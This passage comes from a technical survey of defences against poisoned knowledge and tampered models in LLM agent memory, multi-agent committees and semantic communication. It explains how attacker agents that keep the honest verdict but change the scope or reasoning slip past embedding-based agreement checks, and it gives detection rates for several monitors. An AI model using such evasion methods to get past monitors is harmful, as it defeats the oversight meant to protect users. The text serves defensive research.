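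An operator could also let facts from emails and web pages expire at the end of a task unless the user confirms them. This would discard many planted instructions, but also genuine information, such as a colleague's note that a meeting has moved. A narrower rule would require confirmation only before the agent uses remembered information for a high-stakes action, such as a payment. This would interrupt the user less often, but false entries would stay in memory and could influence smaller decisions.

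### Agreement among language-model agents

The climate committees of Xu and Ounis also show what comparing agents' explanations can detect. Their system groups the agents by verdict, then compares the embeddings of explanations within the largest group. It certifies those agents' shared reasoning only if the embeddings from at least five of them are close enough together.

The researchers first tested the embedding model on four kinds of altered text:

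| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversed claim | "Increases" becomes "reduces" |
| Omitted evidence | The writer deletes "in most cases" |
| False causation | A correlation becomes a cause |
| Invented detail | The text gains a false date, number or institution |

A language model was asked to write the altered texts, keeping their similarity to the original above 0.9 and their length within 5% of the original's. Given one altered and one honest text, the embedding model rated the altered one as more suspicious about 99.5% of the time. It had an advantage because its training data included altered texts from the same kind of prompt.

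This result was weak evidence of how well the committee was protected, because the attackers in the original tests argued for a different verdict from most honest agents. The system therefore nearly always put them in a different group before it compared any explanations, and counting verdicts was enough to exclude them. The original version of the study presented these tests as evidence of safety, but the revised version withdraws that claim.

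The revised study uses attackers who keep the honest verdict. Some change the scope of the conclusion, for example by widening the period it covers, and others replace the reasoning. The table shows how many attacks each check caught when set to reject 5% of honest submissions. The ranges cover attackers who were told to imitate the honest agents' style and attackers who were not. The last two rows come from a smaller test of 40 attacks.

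| Check | Changed scope | Replaced reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 0–2% | 6–8% |
| Share of words in common with other agents | 38–40% | 68–80% |
| GPT-4o rates how well the evidence supports the text | 10–30% | 40–50% |
| Model trained to detect contradictions | 25% | 5% |

Simple word comparison worked best. Embedding models learn to ignore differences in wording, but these attacks depend on small ones, such as changing "some" to "most". Xu and Ounis expect that an attacker who knew about the word comparison could defeat it by rearranging the honest agents' vocabulary to mean something else, but they did not test this.

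They also prove that if an honest and an altered text have the same embedding, no rule that uses only embeddings can tell them apart. In practice the embedding check failed even when the embeddings differed considerably, because honest agents explained the same verdict in very different ways. A threshold loose enough to keep 90% of honest explanations would also have admitted the typical attack of every type.

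Tightening the threshold reduced the share of honest explanations that the system kept from 74% to 38%, and raised the share of attacks it admitted from 85% to 100%. When too few explanations were close together, the system certified only the verdict and accepted everyone who shared it, without comparing their explanations.

In a test on eight tasks, limiting answers to six words reduced the typical distance between honest agents' answers by a factor of about 20, while attacks stayed about as far away as before. Many of the honest answers were then nearly identical, so a program could compare them as text. This suggests that entries in a fixed format are easier to check than free explanations, though they leave out the reasoning.

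Counting verdicts requires a safety margin too. In one case, five honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support". Two attackers also voted "support", creating a tie, which the system's fixed tie-breaking order resolved as "support". Requiring a lead of three votes, more than the number of attackers, guarantees that the winner is also the honest agents' most common verdict. But this requirement reduced the share of tasks on which the committee reached a decision from 90% to 72%.

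A check for agreement will also approve a unanimous verdict that rests on a false entry all ten agents have read.

### Falling back to fuller data

When a check fails, the sender can stop relying on shared knowledge and transmit more of the original data. In the camera system built by Feng and colleagues, where complete descriptions can be nearly eight times as long as shortened ones, even occasional fallback adds up:

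| Share of messages sent in full | Total data, compared with never falling back |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 times |
| 5% | 1.34 times |
| 15% | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 7.8 times |

These complete descriptions are still lists of facts that the camera extracted. If the camera's own model is suspect, the server needs the original images, which are far larger.

An average increase of 7% may be manageable, but a false entry in a common store can trigger fallback on every link at once, so operators must either keep spare capacity or accept long delays. The problem is especially serious for digital twins of remote equipment. Satellites, drones and ships often have weak or intermittent links, so *Twinning for Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Networks* proposes semantic twins, which use a unified knowledge base to reduce the data they need. During fallback, those links would have to carry the fuller data.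 The survey's design framework includes a policy for how often the twin and its physical counterpart exchange data, and a requirement for evidence that justifies an action. A designer could use these to specify which decisions are important enough to require raw readings.

The receiver's prior still affects how it interprets raw data. A twin whose knowledge base strongly associates "apple" with the company may misread even a longer message about the fruit, although the extra context makes that less likely.

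Checking messages at random is better than waiting for a failure. For a random 1% of messages, the sender could transmit the full description along with the usual shortened version, which would add about 8% to the data. The server would interpret the shortened version as usual and compare the result with the full description, which it would read without the shared rules. This could reveal a false rule that both ends hold. But if the rule affected only one message in 100, the server would need to receive about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of checking an affected one.

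### Comparing the defences

The published results do not show which of these defences is best. RobustRAG's tests focus on small numbers of false passages, PRA-RAG's include 20% false texts, and the climate committees have two attackers among ten agents. The studies also measure different things, including guaranteed correct answers, attack success and the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

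Zhang and colleagues found that these defences have no standard benchmark in semantic communication, and that there are critical gaps in metrics and experimental settings. They call for reproducible benchmarks and test systems that include attackers. A useful benchmark would give every defence the same store, attackers and limit on wrongly rejected entries, and would let the attackers adapt to each defence.

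The table below compares the checks by mechanism. A probe is a question that both endpoints answer so they can compare their answers. Source comparison means checking an entry against independent sources, or a model against unrelated models.

| Attack | Digest | Probe | Provenance | Constraints | Source comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry at both ends | No | No | If the recorded source is suspect | If the entry breaks a rule | If enough sources are genuine |
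| Altered copy at one end | Yes | If a question reaches the altered entry | If the change has no valid record | If the change breaks a rule | If the endpoint checks that entry |
| Update withheld from one end | Yes | If a question reaches the updated entry | No | Rarely, since the old entries are usually consistent | If the sources are more recent |
| Tampered model | If the tampering came after signing | If it changes the answers to the test questions | If the training records reveal a suspect source | If the output breaks a rule | If the other models lack the same flaw |
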